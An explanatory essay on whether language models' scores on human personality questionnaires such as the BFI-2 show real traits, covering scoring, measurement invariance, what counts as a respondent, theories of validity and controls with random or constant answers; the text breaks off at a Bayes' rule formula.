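# Whether human-like questionnaire scores show that a language model has a trait

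## How a questionnaire score is read as a trait

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about oneself, such as "I am talkative", which a person rates from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Psychologists add up the ratings and treat the total as a measure of a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting the next word or part of a word from the text before it. A model usually rates every statement, so its answers can be scored in the same way as a person's, but researchers disagree about what the score means.

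In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) give a simplified example of a common type of study, in which researchers ask whether the personality profiles of language models match those of humans. They give a model a current test of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and openness). They find no statistically significant difference between the model's average scores and people's, and infer that the model's personality is human-like. Sühr and colleagues reject that inference, for reasons discussed in later sections. Judging it first requires knowing what the scores mean for people.

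### From answers to a score

Their example uses the Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2), which Soto and John developed in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* as a revision of a 44-item inventory from 1991. It has 60 statements, or items, twelve for each trait. Each item completes the phrase "I am someone who ...", and the respondent answers 1 (disagree strongly), 2 (disagree a little), 3 (neutral or no opinion), 4 (agree a little) or 5 (agree strongly).

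Half of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them lowers the trait score. For example, "Tends to be quiet" is a reverse-keyed item for extraversion. Before averaging the answers, the scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. Without this step, an extreme extravert who gave six 5s and six 1s would average 3, and so would an extreme introvert who gave the opposite answers. Soto and John reverse-keyed exactly half the items so that the effect of a habit of agreeing with everything would cancel out.

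Here are the twelve extraversion items with one respondent's invented answers.

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outgoing, sociable | normal | 4 | 4 |
| Has an assertive personality | normal | 3 | 3 |
| Rarely feels excited or eager | reversed | 2 | 4 |
| Tends to be quiet | reversed | 3 | 3 |
| Is dominant, acts as a leader | normal | 2 | 2 |
| Is less active than other people | reversed | 2 | 4 |
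| Is sometimes shy, introverted | reversed | 4 | 2 |
| Finds it hard to influence people | reversed | 3 | 3 |
| Is full of energy | normal | 4 | 4 |
| Is talkative | normal | 4 | 4 |
| Prefers to have others take charge | reversed | 3 | 3 |
| Shows a lot of enthusiasm | normal | 5 | 5 |

The scored answers add up to 41, or 3.42 per item. Either figure can serve as the sum-score, but the published averages for the BFI-2 are per item. The sum-score omits much of the detail in the answers. This respondent averages 4.25 on the four items about energy and only 2.75 on the four about assertiveness, and someone with the reverse pattern could also score 41.

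To tell whether 3.42 is high or low, the scorer needs human norms, which are the mean and spread of scores in a reference sample of people. Among 1,000 visitors to a personality-test website, Soto and John found a mean extraversion score of 3.23 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.80. The invented respondent's score is therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation above that group's average, which a psychologist might report as "slightly more extraverted than most".

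### The trait behind the answers

"Slightly more extraverted" is a claim about the person, and twelve circled numbers only support it given a theory of where the numbers came from. The usual theory is that a latent trait, an unobserved characteristic of the respondent, is a common cause of all twelve answers. Sühr and colleagues write it as a linear equation, while noting that the true relationship need not be a straight line:

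$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

$X_i$ is the answer to item $i$, and $\xi$ (xi) is the respondent's true level of the trait. $\lambda_i$ (lambda) is the item's loading, the number of points the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. $\alpha_i$ (alpha) is the item's baseline, the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero. Researchers commonly set zero at the population average. $\varepsilon_i$ (epsilon) is everything else that affected the answer, such as a misread word or a bad mood.

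Suppose "Is talkative" has a baseline of 3.3 and a loading of 0.8 (invented values). A person one unit above average in extraversion should answer around 4.1, and a person one unit below average, around 2.5. If the first person circles 4, the leftover $\varepsilon$ is −0.1. A reverse-keyed item has a negative loading until the scorer reverses its answers.

Averaging the twelve scored answers averages each part of the equation:

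$$\bar X = \bar\alpha + \bar\lambda\,\xi + \bar\varepsilon$$

If the parts of the 12 answers that the trait doesn't explain are independent of one another and similar in size, averaging the answers divides the standard deviation of this noise by √12, or about 3.5. The trait affects every answer, so averaging doesn't shrink its contribution. The case for sum-scores rests entirely on this reduction in noise relative to the trait.

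The case for reading a score as a trait depends on the loadings. If they were zero for some kind of respondent, the average would be baseline plus noise. It would still fall between 1 and 5, and nobody could tell from the number alone that the trait $\xi$ had no effect on it. A loading is a property of a population. It is the covariance of the answer with the trait, divided by the variance of the trait, so researchers can estimate it only from respondents who differ in the trait. The loadings of the BFI-2 come from human respondents. Anyone who interprets a language model's score as they would a person's assumes that the same baselines and loadings hold for the language model. This property is called measurement invariance, and it needs a separate test.

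### How psychologists build the instrument

Soto and John began with a model of the traits, choosing three narrower facets for each of the Big Five from earlier research. For extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy level. To find wording for the items, they used data from adults in Oregon who had, over several years, rated themselves on 885 adjectives and 2,552 short phrases. They searched these ratings for content that was related to one trait and little else. "Act as a leader" correlated .39 with extraversion (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and .25 with conscientiousness, its next closest trait. They combined it with the adjective "dominant" to make the fifth item in the table above. This work produced a pool of 110 candidate items.

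A thousand adults from English-speaking countries, most under 30 and 79% living in the United States, then answered all 110 items on the website. Soto and John cut the pool to 60 items, using statistics and judgments of content and readability. The standard statistical tool is factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together from person to person and represents each group by one underlying dimension. Soto and John used a close relative, principal components analysis, at this stage. Each of the 60 items loaded most strongly on the component for the trait it was meant to measure.

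Items picked for doing well in one sample will have done well partly by luck. So Soto and John repeated the analysis on 1,000 new visitors to the website and 470 psychology students, whose answers had not been used to pick the items, and found the same five groups of items again.

The norms come from those last two samples, and their averages differ. The students averaged 3.66 on openness, which Soto and John label open-mindedness, and the website visitors averaged 3.92. A person who scores 3.42 is about 0.4 standard deviations below the students' average and nearly 0.8 below the visitors'. Soto and John find the gap unsurprising, given the kind of people who go online for feedback on their personality. The human averages that Sühr and colleagues report, from 2.89 (negative emotionality) to 3.66 (agreeableness), are the students'; the visitors' range from 3.07 to 3.92. Colby College's *The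 Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, the official page for the questionnaire, has another set of norms from representative samples of US adults. Anyone who compares a model's score with "the human average" should say which of these groups the average comes from.

Giving a test to a new population can change what its items measure, as well as the mean score. Sühr and colleagues give the example of sixth-graders taking an undergraduate mathematics exam. Their marks would vary, but the variation might depend more on who can use a phone under the desk than on who is good at mathematics. Language models belong to none of the populations that Soto and John sampled, so whether their items measure the same traits in a model is an open question at the outset.

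### Reliability and validity

Sühr and colleagues also imagine a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may well return a value, although the robot has no pulse. If it reads 72 every time, its readings are perfectly reliable, because reliability is freedom from random error, whatever is being measured. But the readings have no validity as a measurement of pulse, because validity depends on whether a reading supports the interpretation placed on it.

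Soto and John gathered evidence on both counts for the BFI-2. The twelve extraversion answers are consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of .88 out of a maximum of 1. When 110 students retook the test after eight weeks, their two extraversion scores correlated at .84. Both figures concern reliability and don't show what the scale measures. Testing that required evidence beyond the respondents' own answers, so Soto and John asked a friend, partner or other acquaintance of each of 184 students to describe the student. Self-ratings and acquaintance ratings of extraversion correlated at .69. The acquaintances filled in the same 60 items, so their ratings are not a wholly separate measurement, but the correlation is hard to explain if the self-ratings reflect nothing about the person. Soto and John also compared the scores with other personality tests, measures of well-being and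 the students' accounts of what they had done in the past six months. Psychologists call the accumulated evidence of this kind, for and against, construct validity.

### How language models came to take the tests

The idea of giving machines psychological tests is much older than language models. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the 1960s, when Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from an intelligence test. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, later proposed building a single program that could take a whole standard intelligence test. In the early 2000s the approach became known as "psychometric AI". Nearly all of this work concerned ability, where an answer can be right or wrong.

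Personality questionnaires have no right answers, and giving one to a program made little sense until programs could handle ordinary language. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) used fifty Big Five statements, scored from 1 to 5 and averaged for each trait, as they are for people. A few months later, in *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) ran a study very close to the schematic one. They gave GPT-3, then the most prominent language model, the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, which covers versions of the Big Five traits plus a sixth, honesty-humility. They put each item in a separate prompt. They collected 100 answers per item at each of ten settings of the temperature, a parameter that controls how random the choice of words is, and one answer per item at temperature zero, where the output does not vary.

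GPT-3's average extraversion score was 3.51, compared with 3.47 for male and 3.49 for female college students in the reference data. It scored fairly high on honesty-humility and fairly low on emotionality, and Miotto and colleagues interpreted its scores on the remaining traits as implying an "average" personality. They acknowledged that the results might instead reflect GPT-3's training text, which may have included the questionnaire and perhaps articles describing typical results.

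GPT-3's extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with roughly 0.6 among people. Miotto and colleagues thought that such low variance might be evidence of a consistent personality. But the human figure describes differences between individuals, while GPT-3's describes variation in one model's repeated answers. A small spread of that kind is evidence that the scores are reliable, but scores can be reliable without measuring a trait. The reliability also depended on how the questions were asked. On a second questionnaire, about values, Miotto and colleagues tried adding the model's earlier answers to each prompt, which is closer to how a person fills in a questionnaire. The model's score for the importance of security fell from 5.87 to 2.69 on a six-point scale.

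Pellert and colleagues gave the older 44-item Big Five Inventory to a set of smaller models. For each item, they took the probabilities that a model assigned to the five answer options, rather than a written answer, and combined these into trait scores. The English-language models had similar scores, high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism (the older name for negative emotionality). Pellert and colleagues describe this profile as "relatively balanced and well-adapted".

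They take care to say that this is not a description of a person, although it sounds like one. They write that models acquire psychological traits "metaphorically speaking". The training text carries traces of the personalities, values and prejudices of the many people who wrote it, and a model trained to predict such text will exhibit those characteristics or, "more precisely, mimic" them. They warn against anthropomorphizing what they call mere prediction machines. Later writers have made much the same distinction. In their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the word "construct" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it.

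Pellert and colleagues use the metaphor without claiming anything about a model's inner life, but they still expect the model's profile to show in its other output, for example when a company uses it to screen job applicants. A questionnaire score alone cannot confirm this empirical prediction. They acknowledge that several of their assumptions are untested and that it is not yet known how such traits affect a model's behaviour in use.

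## Stating the claim, the respondent and the standard of proof

Pellert and colleagues made two claims about their scores: that the models answer the questionnaire with a certain profile, and that the same profile will appear in whatever else the models write. Evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other, and if a study doesn't specify which claim it is testing, almost any result can be consistent with it. Sühr and colleagues take a stricter rule from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted researchers to put a theory in "grave danger" by running tests it would probably fail if it were false. Researchers can't design such a test until they have settled what the claim is, what counts as a respondent, and how much evidence would be enough.

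### Four claims about one score

Suppose a language model averages 4.4 on the agreeableness items of the BFI-2. A researcher who reports this score could be making any of four claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Meaning for agreeableness | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A reproducible pattern | The model scores about 4.4 whenever someone gives it the questionnaire under stated conditions | The score drops to 3.1 when the items come in another order |
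| Prediction | Models with higher scores give way more often in negotiations | Across models, scores have no relation to concessions |
| A trait, perhaps peculiar to models | One property of a model affects both its answers and its concessions | Extra training moves the answers and leaves the concessions where they were |
| The human trait | That property is the one the questionnaire measures in people | The items go together differently in models and in people |

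Scores are reproducible only under certain conditions, and the claim should state them. For example, GPT-3's score for the importance of security depended heavily on whether the prompt contained the model's earlier answers. When Ye and colleagues write of a model's "constructs", they claim only a reproducible pattern. A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm can also produce a reproducible pattern, even though the arm has no heart.

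Prediction depends on reproducibility, because random error in a score limits how well it can predict anything. If errors are independent, the correlation between a score and a behaviour cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A questionnaire with a reliability of .49 can therefore correlate at most .70 with a perfectly measured behaviour. But prediction doesn't require a trait. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts something he does care about. A developer who trains a model to describe itself warmly, and separately trains it to give way in arguments, will produce a correlation between the two that an employer could use in the same way.

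To claim that a model has a trait is to claim that its answers and behavior have a common cause, which might be one that people don't have. For example, models might differ mainly in how strongly they try to please whoever wrote the prompt. A model that tries hard to please might rate itself agreeable, conscientious and calm, and might also make more concessions, so one property would affect several Big Five scores at once. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) allow that models may have some latent trait worth calling "personality". They add that nobody knows whether it would have anything in common with human personality, and that a measure of the human trait could not be used to measure the model's.

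Someone who claims that a model has the human trait needs to show measurement invariance between models and people, and also what Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence, meaning that a word such as "agreeableness" refers to the same thing in both.

All four claims concern answers, behaviour and the causes of both, not felt experience. The human-trait claim comes closest to being about experience, because psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave. Sühr and colleagues doubt that the concept can transfer to models without evidence of internal states that deserve to be called thinking or feeling. Anyone who makes the human-trait claim should therefore explain what "feel" means in it. A study can test for feeling if the word means a state with certain effects on behaviour, but the questionnaire provides no evidence about whether a model has felt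 experience.

### What counts as a respondent

Psychologists use a questionnaire on individuals but validate it on groups, and with people it is easy to tell an individual from a group. Sühr and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population of possible answers from which each run draws one member. They found that researchers treat models both ways, without agreeing on which is right. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, describe the same ambiguity. A model trained on the writing of countless people might approximate that whole population or be more like a single "average" person.

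If a model is one individual, researchers can still give it a questionnaire and see where its score falls among people's. Sühr and colleagues did this in 2023 when they compared the answering habits of single models with those of about a million human respondents. But as Peereboom and colleagues point out, no instrument can be validated on one individual. A loading is a covariance divided by a variance, and both are zero for a single respondent whose trait level stays fixed. The loading is therefore undefined, however much data is collected from that respondent.

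Peereboom and colleagues explicitly assumed that a model is a population. They collected 401 runs from each of three GPT models to match a sample of 401 people, and drew a temperature between 0 and 1 for each run to vary the answers. One of the models, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, still gave the same answer to some items every time, so they had to leave it out of the analysis of how items vary together.

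The trouble with this choice is easiest to see in a short calculation. Write the score of model $m$ on run $r$ as

$$Y_{mr} = \mu + u_m + e_{mr}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all language models, $u_m$ is how far this model lies from that average, and $e_{mr}$ is how far this run lies from the model's own average. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the differences between models and $\sigma$ that of the differences between runs. If a researcher tests $M$ independently chosen models with $n$ independent runs each, the variance of the overall mean, as an estimate of $\mu$, is

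$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}$$

Miotto and colleagues found a spread of $\sigma$ = 0.14 in GPT-3's extraversion scores. Suppose the spread between models, $\tau$, is 0.5, an invented value. Four hundred runs of one model then estimate that model's own average with a standard error of 0.007. The same runs estimate the average for language models in general with a standard error of 0.50, and another 4,000 runs of that model would still leave it at 0.50. Forty runs of each of ten models, also 400 questionnaires in total, would reduce it to 0.16. Statisticians sometimes convert such data into an effective sample size, which for $n$ runs of one model is $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between models. Here $\rho$ is .93, so 400 runs of one model contain about as much information on models in general as 1.08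 respondents.

A standard significance test doesn't account for repeated runs coming from the same model under the same prompt. If a researcher enters 400 such runs as 400 respondents and compares them with 365 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, a gap of 0.1 will be significant. That result may be sound for that model under that prompt, but it provides hardly any evidence about language models in general.

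Repeated runs measure how likely a particular language model is to give each answer, which psychologists cannot measure for a particular person. In a thought experiment, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick imagined asking one person the same question repeatedly, with brainwashing in between so that no answer affected the next. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, point out that assumptions about one person's answer probabilities are untestable because nobody can run this experiment. It is routine with a language model because each run starts from the same parameters and an empty conversation.

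How a run is put together also matters. If each item has its own prompt and nothing else differs between runs, the sixty answers in "run 17" share only a label. Someone could shuffle each item's answers among the runs without losing any information, and any correlation between items would be due to chance. If all the items share one prompt, real correlations can appear, but they may arise because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Changing the temperature from run to run could also make items vary together without a trait, because a higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common on every item at once.

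Persona prompts produce much more variety. The researcher puts a description before the questionnaire, such as "answer as if you are an introvert", and counts each description as a separate respondent. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues used personas to collect 100 completed questionnaires with a separate prompt for each item, and another 100 with all the items in one conversation. In a third setting, they used no personas and created variation by fixing the answer to the first item in advance. Without personas or a fixed first answer, the responses varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. Sühr and colleagues warn that nobody knows how persona instructions affect the validity of a personality test, even when the respondents are human.

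Suppose an actor fills in a questionnaire as 100 different characters, such as Hamlet and Falstaff. If the answers vary as they do between real people, the actor understands people well, but the answers do not show whether the actor is an introvert. Likewise, a population of personas supports claims about the characters a model can portray, and the researcher who wrote the list of characters has decided how they differ. This population is the right one for some purposes. For example, a company that gives its chatbot a persona may want to know whether the persona's score predicts how the chatbot will treat customers.

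Treating many models as a population, with each model as one respondent, is closest to what psychologists do with people. Sühr and colleagues mention a single public leaderboard with more than 4,500 models. Many of these models are related, however, because developers often adjust the same base model or train on overlapping text. A hundred variants of one base model may therefore amount to only a few independent respondents. The researcher also has to say which models the sample represents. Studies of people can specify a population such as "adults living in the United States", but there is no standard equivalent for models.

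The number of models tested also matters. If scores and behaviour correlate at .50 across ten independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.19 to .86, which includes zero. With a hundred models, it runs from .34 to .63. A study of ten models can therefore be too small to test whether scores predict behaviour, even if it measures each model's scores very precisely.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

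Even a researcher who accepts that a model's runs form a population has to explain why the Big Five should appear in them. The Big Five summarise how people differ from one another, and a pattern of differences between people need not hold within any one person.

In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) give an example in which a researcher asks several people to record every evening how much they drank and how anxious they feel. Each person is less anxious after a drink. The researcher then asks a large sample the same questions on a single evening, and finds that those who drank more are more anxious. Both results are correct, because people who usually drink more are also usually more anxious, even though each person is less anxious after a drink.

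A finding at one level safely generalizes to the other only if the process is ergodic, a term that Peter Molenaar brought into psychology from thermodynamics. According to Hamaker and Schuurman, the process must be both stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning that these are the same for everyone in the population. Molenaar argued in 2004 that psychological processes are extremely unlikely to meet both conditions, and that psychology was incomplete without studying single individuals over time.

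In personality research, a structure found across people may not describe each individual. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which Molenaar and others gave each artificial person a different structure, with one factor for some, two for others, and so on. A simple model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between these people very well, although it was wrong for most of them. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a 1998 study by Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf, who found substantial discrepancies between the five-factor structure across people and the structure of individuals' changes over time.

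They also make a non-statistical argument, in which Einstein takes an intelligence test and reaches the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. This explanation of his answer includes perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence. In the standard measurement model, intelligence explains why Einstein scores higher than somebody else, but his own level is a constant. A cause has to vary with its effect, at least hypothetically, so a constant cannot cause his answers. Height can explain both differences between people and changes within one person, since platform shoes let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence or extraversion works this way.

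Borsboom and colleagues sort constructs by how differences between people relate to changes within each person. A construct is locally homogeneous if one dimension describes both, as might be true of arousal. A locally heterogeneous construct has a clear structure between people, but the structure within a person varies from one person to another. A highly stable trait would be locally irrelevant. It separates people from one another, but a person's repeated answers would vary almost entirely through error, so a factor analysis of them would find almost no structure.

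When each run of a model is treated as a separate respondent, a model with a perfectly stable level of extraversion should show no extraversion factor, because its extraversion doesn't vary between runs. Failing to find the Big Five across runs is therefore weak evidence against a trait, and finding them could be due to the effects of context or temperature. Factor analyses of runs and personas, discussed in a later section, test the choice of respondent as much as the trait.

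It also affects how to word a claim. "This model concedes because it is agreeable" explains one respondent's behavior, which the questionnaire's measurement model doesn't support even for people. The corresponding claim about differences is "Models that differ in this property differ in their answers and concessions as a result", and testing it requires many models. A claim about what happens inside one model needs evidence about that model's processes.

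### When is a test valid?

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. The disagreement goes back to the lack of a perfect measure of traits such as anxiety or extraversion against which to check a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking many predictions instead. They imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking and .68 with an established anxiety scale. X is almost unrelated to social class, career aims or values, though it would probably be related to them if it measured ambition. Together, these results make anxiety a much better explanation than ambition, although no single result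 would be enough.

Cronbach and Meehl call the background theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs to one another and to observable things. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve observable things. Confidence in a test grows as the network's predictions come true, and it grows more when those predictions cover very different kinds of behaviour. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Researchers may revise the theory, but they then need fresh data to test the revision. Cronbach and Meehl warn that repeatedly blaming the theory to save the test leads to "delusion". Even after many successful predictions, an interpretation of the test is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

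The strength of this view is that it lets research start before anyone can say exactly what a trait is. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later used the readings to correct that sense. Research on models could proceed in the same way, but researchers have so far established very little of a network for them. Sühr and colleagues noted in 2023 that a network for models might be completely different from the human one and share no constructs with it. Many predictions about human extraverts, such as those about friendships or parties, can't be tested on a chatbot. Human research often falls short of the same ideal. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Researchers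 who skip this work on models can't use evidence from people in its place.

In an influential 1989 chapter, Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on a score. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure in which the researcher writes out the steps from the answers to the conclusion and defends each one: that the scoring rule is sensible, that the score would be similar with other items and on other occasions, that it extends to behaviour outside the test, and that it justifies the decision at hand. More ambitious conclusions need more steps. The main advantage of this approach is that researchers can judge a score separately for each purpose. A model's agreeableness score might predict reasonably well how polite its emails will be, but not whether it will refuse a harmful request.

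The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations issued in their current form in 2014, take a similar position. They treat validity as a single concept and describe five kinds of evidence for it. Applied to a language model, these would be:

- **Test content.** Do the items cover the trait, and do they make sense for this respondent? It is unclear what "Is full of energy" would mean for a chatbot.
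- **Response processes.** How does the respondent get from the item to the answer? A model might be recalling published results for the questionnaire.
- **Internal structure.** Do the answers vary together in the way that the theory of the trait requires?
- **Relations to other variables.** Does the score go with the behaviours and other tests that it should go with, and stay apart from the rest?
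- **Consequences of testing.** What happens when people act on the scores, for instance when a company picks a model by its profile?

The *Standards* don't require all five kinds of evidence for every use. The kinds that matter depend on the proposed interpretation, which is another reason to state the claim first.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue for a simpler definition of validity. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlations with other attributes don't enter into the definition. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. Validity in this sense is a fact about the test that doesn't come in degrees or depend on whether anybody has evidence for it. A valid test can be very noisy, and a test can predict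 well without being valid. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores.

*The end of construct validity* attacks the view that validity belongs to interpretations. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then the interpretation "this test measures nothing" can be highly valid. On this view, seventeenth-century measures of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, would also have been valid until chemists refuted the theory. A follower of Messick can reply that this is only an unfamiliar use of the word "valid". Evidence can support the conclusion that a questionnaire measures nothing in a language model, and a researcher should be able to report that. The objection still matters for the stronger claims, because no amount of favourable evidence makes a trait exist.

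The causal definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe a latent trait directly to check that it exists. Peereboom and colleagues accept the definition and conclude that validity is a theoretical problem, and that data can make a claim of validity more or less plausible but cannot settle it. They add that the substantive theory this requires does not yet exist for language models. Researchers can, however, alter a model's internals and observe the result, which is an advantage over studying people. Later sections discuss such interventions as causal evidence.

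### One model and several verdicts

An invented case shows how much these views can differ. A researcher gives the agreeableness items to 60 unrelated language models and has each of them haggle over prices with a scripted buyer. One model, M, scores 4.6, near the top, and concedes a lot. Across the 60 models, scores stay stable when the items are reworded, and they correlate .60 with concessions and .50 with how gently a model criticises a user's draft. The researcher doesn't know that developers who want a polite product train the model in two unconnected ways. Training on warm self-descriptions raises its questionnaire score, and training on dialogues in which the assistant is gentle and gives way changes its behaviour. Nothing inside M links its answers to its concessions.

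Cronbach and Meehl would count the researcher's two successful predictions as some support for the interpretation. They would want successful predictions about other kinds of situations before adopting it, because both of these concern polite conversation. If someone then retrained M without the self-descriptions, and its score fell while its concessions stayed the same, they would expect the researcher to split the construct in two or abandon it.

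A follower of Kane would first ask what the score is for. A shop that wants a chatbot customers can't easily haggle with has a decent argument for avoiding M. That argument still holds after the discovery of the two kinds of training, as long as developers keep combining them. The claim that M *is* agreeable lacks such support, because nobody has argued for inferring a common cause from the behaviour.

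By Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, the questionnaire was never a valid test of agreeableness in these models, even when every correlation looked good. It may be a valid test of how much warm self-description a model has absorbed, since that exists and does cause the scores.

Suppose instead that one property of the models affects both their answers and their concessions, but the answers are so erratic that the correlation is only .15. The questionnaire is valid for that property by the causal definition. But it is useless to the shop, and Cronbach and Meehl would see little reason to adopt the interpretation.

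The standard of proof depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only a reproducible pattern or a prediction can support it with Kane's kind of argument, without showing that any trait exists. Attributing a trait means claiming that something exists and has effects, so the causal definition must be met. The best available way to test this is to use Cronbach and Meehl's network together with interventions.

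Before testing any model, the researcher in this example could have written: "Among chat models built on different base models, one property raises both agreeableness scores and concessions in negotiation. The respondents are 60 models, each with 20 runs averaged into one score. The claim fails if scores and concessions correlate below .30, or if training that changes the scores does not change the concessions." The claim would have failed for M and the other 59 models because, although the correlation was high enough, training changed the scores without changing the concessions.

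## What a score close to the human average shows

Sühr and colleagues argue that a match between a model's average scores and people's is not sufficient evidence of a trait, because a respondent without the trait can easily produce the same averages. The example study they criticise does not specify what result would count as failure.

### Average scores without a trait

The students in Soto and John's sample averaged between 2.89 and 3.66 on the five BFI-2 traits, close to the scale's midpoint of 3. A respondent can score in that range without reading the items.

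One way is to give every item the same answer. Because half of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, someone who circles 5 throughout gets six 5s and six 1s after scoring. The average is 3. Circling 4 throughout gives six 4s and six 2s, which also average 3. If $c$ is the repeated answer and $p$ is the share of reverse-keyed items, the score is

$$(1-p)\,c + p\,(6-c)$$

which equals 3 for any $c$ when $p = 1/2$. Balanced keying cancels out a habit of agreeing, but the resulting score looks like an ordinary person's.

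Some models give the same answer to every item. Sühr and colleagues observed this in 2023 in models trained to follow instructions. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, and five returned the same number for every item. All five were freely downloadable and most were small, so constant answers are a more plausible explanation for a small model's score than for a leading one's.

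Another way is to answer at random. A respondent who picks each of the five answers equally often averages 3 per item, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Flipping a random answer gives another random answer, so the keying makes no difference. The average of twelve such answers has a standard deviation of 1.41/√12, or 0.41. It falls within half a point of 2.89 about 76% of the time, and within half a point of 3.66 about 38% of the time. (A normal curve gives 35% for 3.66, because it ignores the fact that scores move in steps of one twelfth.)

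Here are both kinds of respondent beside the students' averages for all five traits.

| Trait | Students' average | Gap if every answer is the same | Chance that random answers come within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.25 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 0.66 | 38% |
| Conscientiousness | 3.44 | 0.44 | 53% |
| Negative emotionality | 2.89 | 0.11 | 76% |
| Openness | 3.66 | 0.66 | 38% |

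The constant answerer scores within half a point of the students' average on three of the five traits, and the random answerer does so on 2.8 traits on average. Random answers come that close on all five traits at once about 4% of the time, and constant answers never do.

### Risky predictions

Predicting that a model will score within half a point of 2.89 on negative emotionality does not put a theory in the "grave danger" of refutation that Meehl wanted, since rolling a five-sided die for each answer would produce such a score three times out of four. A failed prediction wouldn't count much against the theory either because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, a researcher whose model scores far from the average can always say that it has a different personality.

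They compare this with the early evaluation of saliency maps, which are images highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to how a neural network classified it. The maps often looked sensible, which people took as a sign that they explained the network's decisions. But similar-looking maps appeared even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A sensible-looking map was therefore poor evidence that the method revealed anything about what a trained network does.

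The network with random weights served as a control, and a questionnaire study can include a similar control with little extra work. The researcher scores a set of random answers and a set of constant answers with the same key used for the model, then compares those scores with the human averages in the same way. If they also count as a match, the comparison can't support a claim about the model.

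A model's answers can resemble those of a group of people simply because the group's answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to 43 language models. The models favoured answers in certain positions or with certain labels, such as "A". When the researchers corrected for this by shuffling the order of the answers, the models' responses were close to uniformly random, meaning each option was about equally likely, whatever the model's size or training data. Other researchers had used such surveys to work out whose opinions a model best represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the models consistently seemed to represent the groups whose own answers were closest to uniform.

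The leading models of 2026 don't answer at random, however. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine recent models, five times each in Chinese and in English, and most models' answers were highly consistent from one run to the next. For such models, a result should at minimum differ from what random answers would produce, but that difference doesn't rule out explanations other than the trait.

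### How much a match is worth

The weight of a match depends on how probable it is under each explanation. Bayes' rule puts this as

$$\frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{trait})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{trait})}{P(\text{rival})}$$

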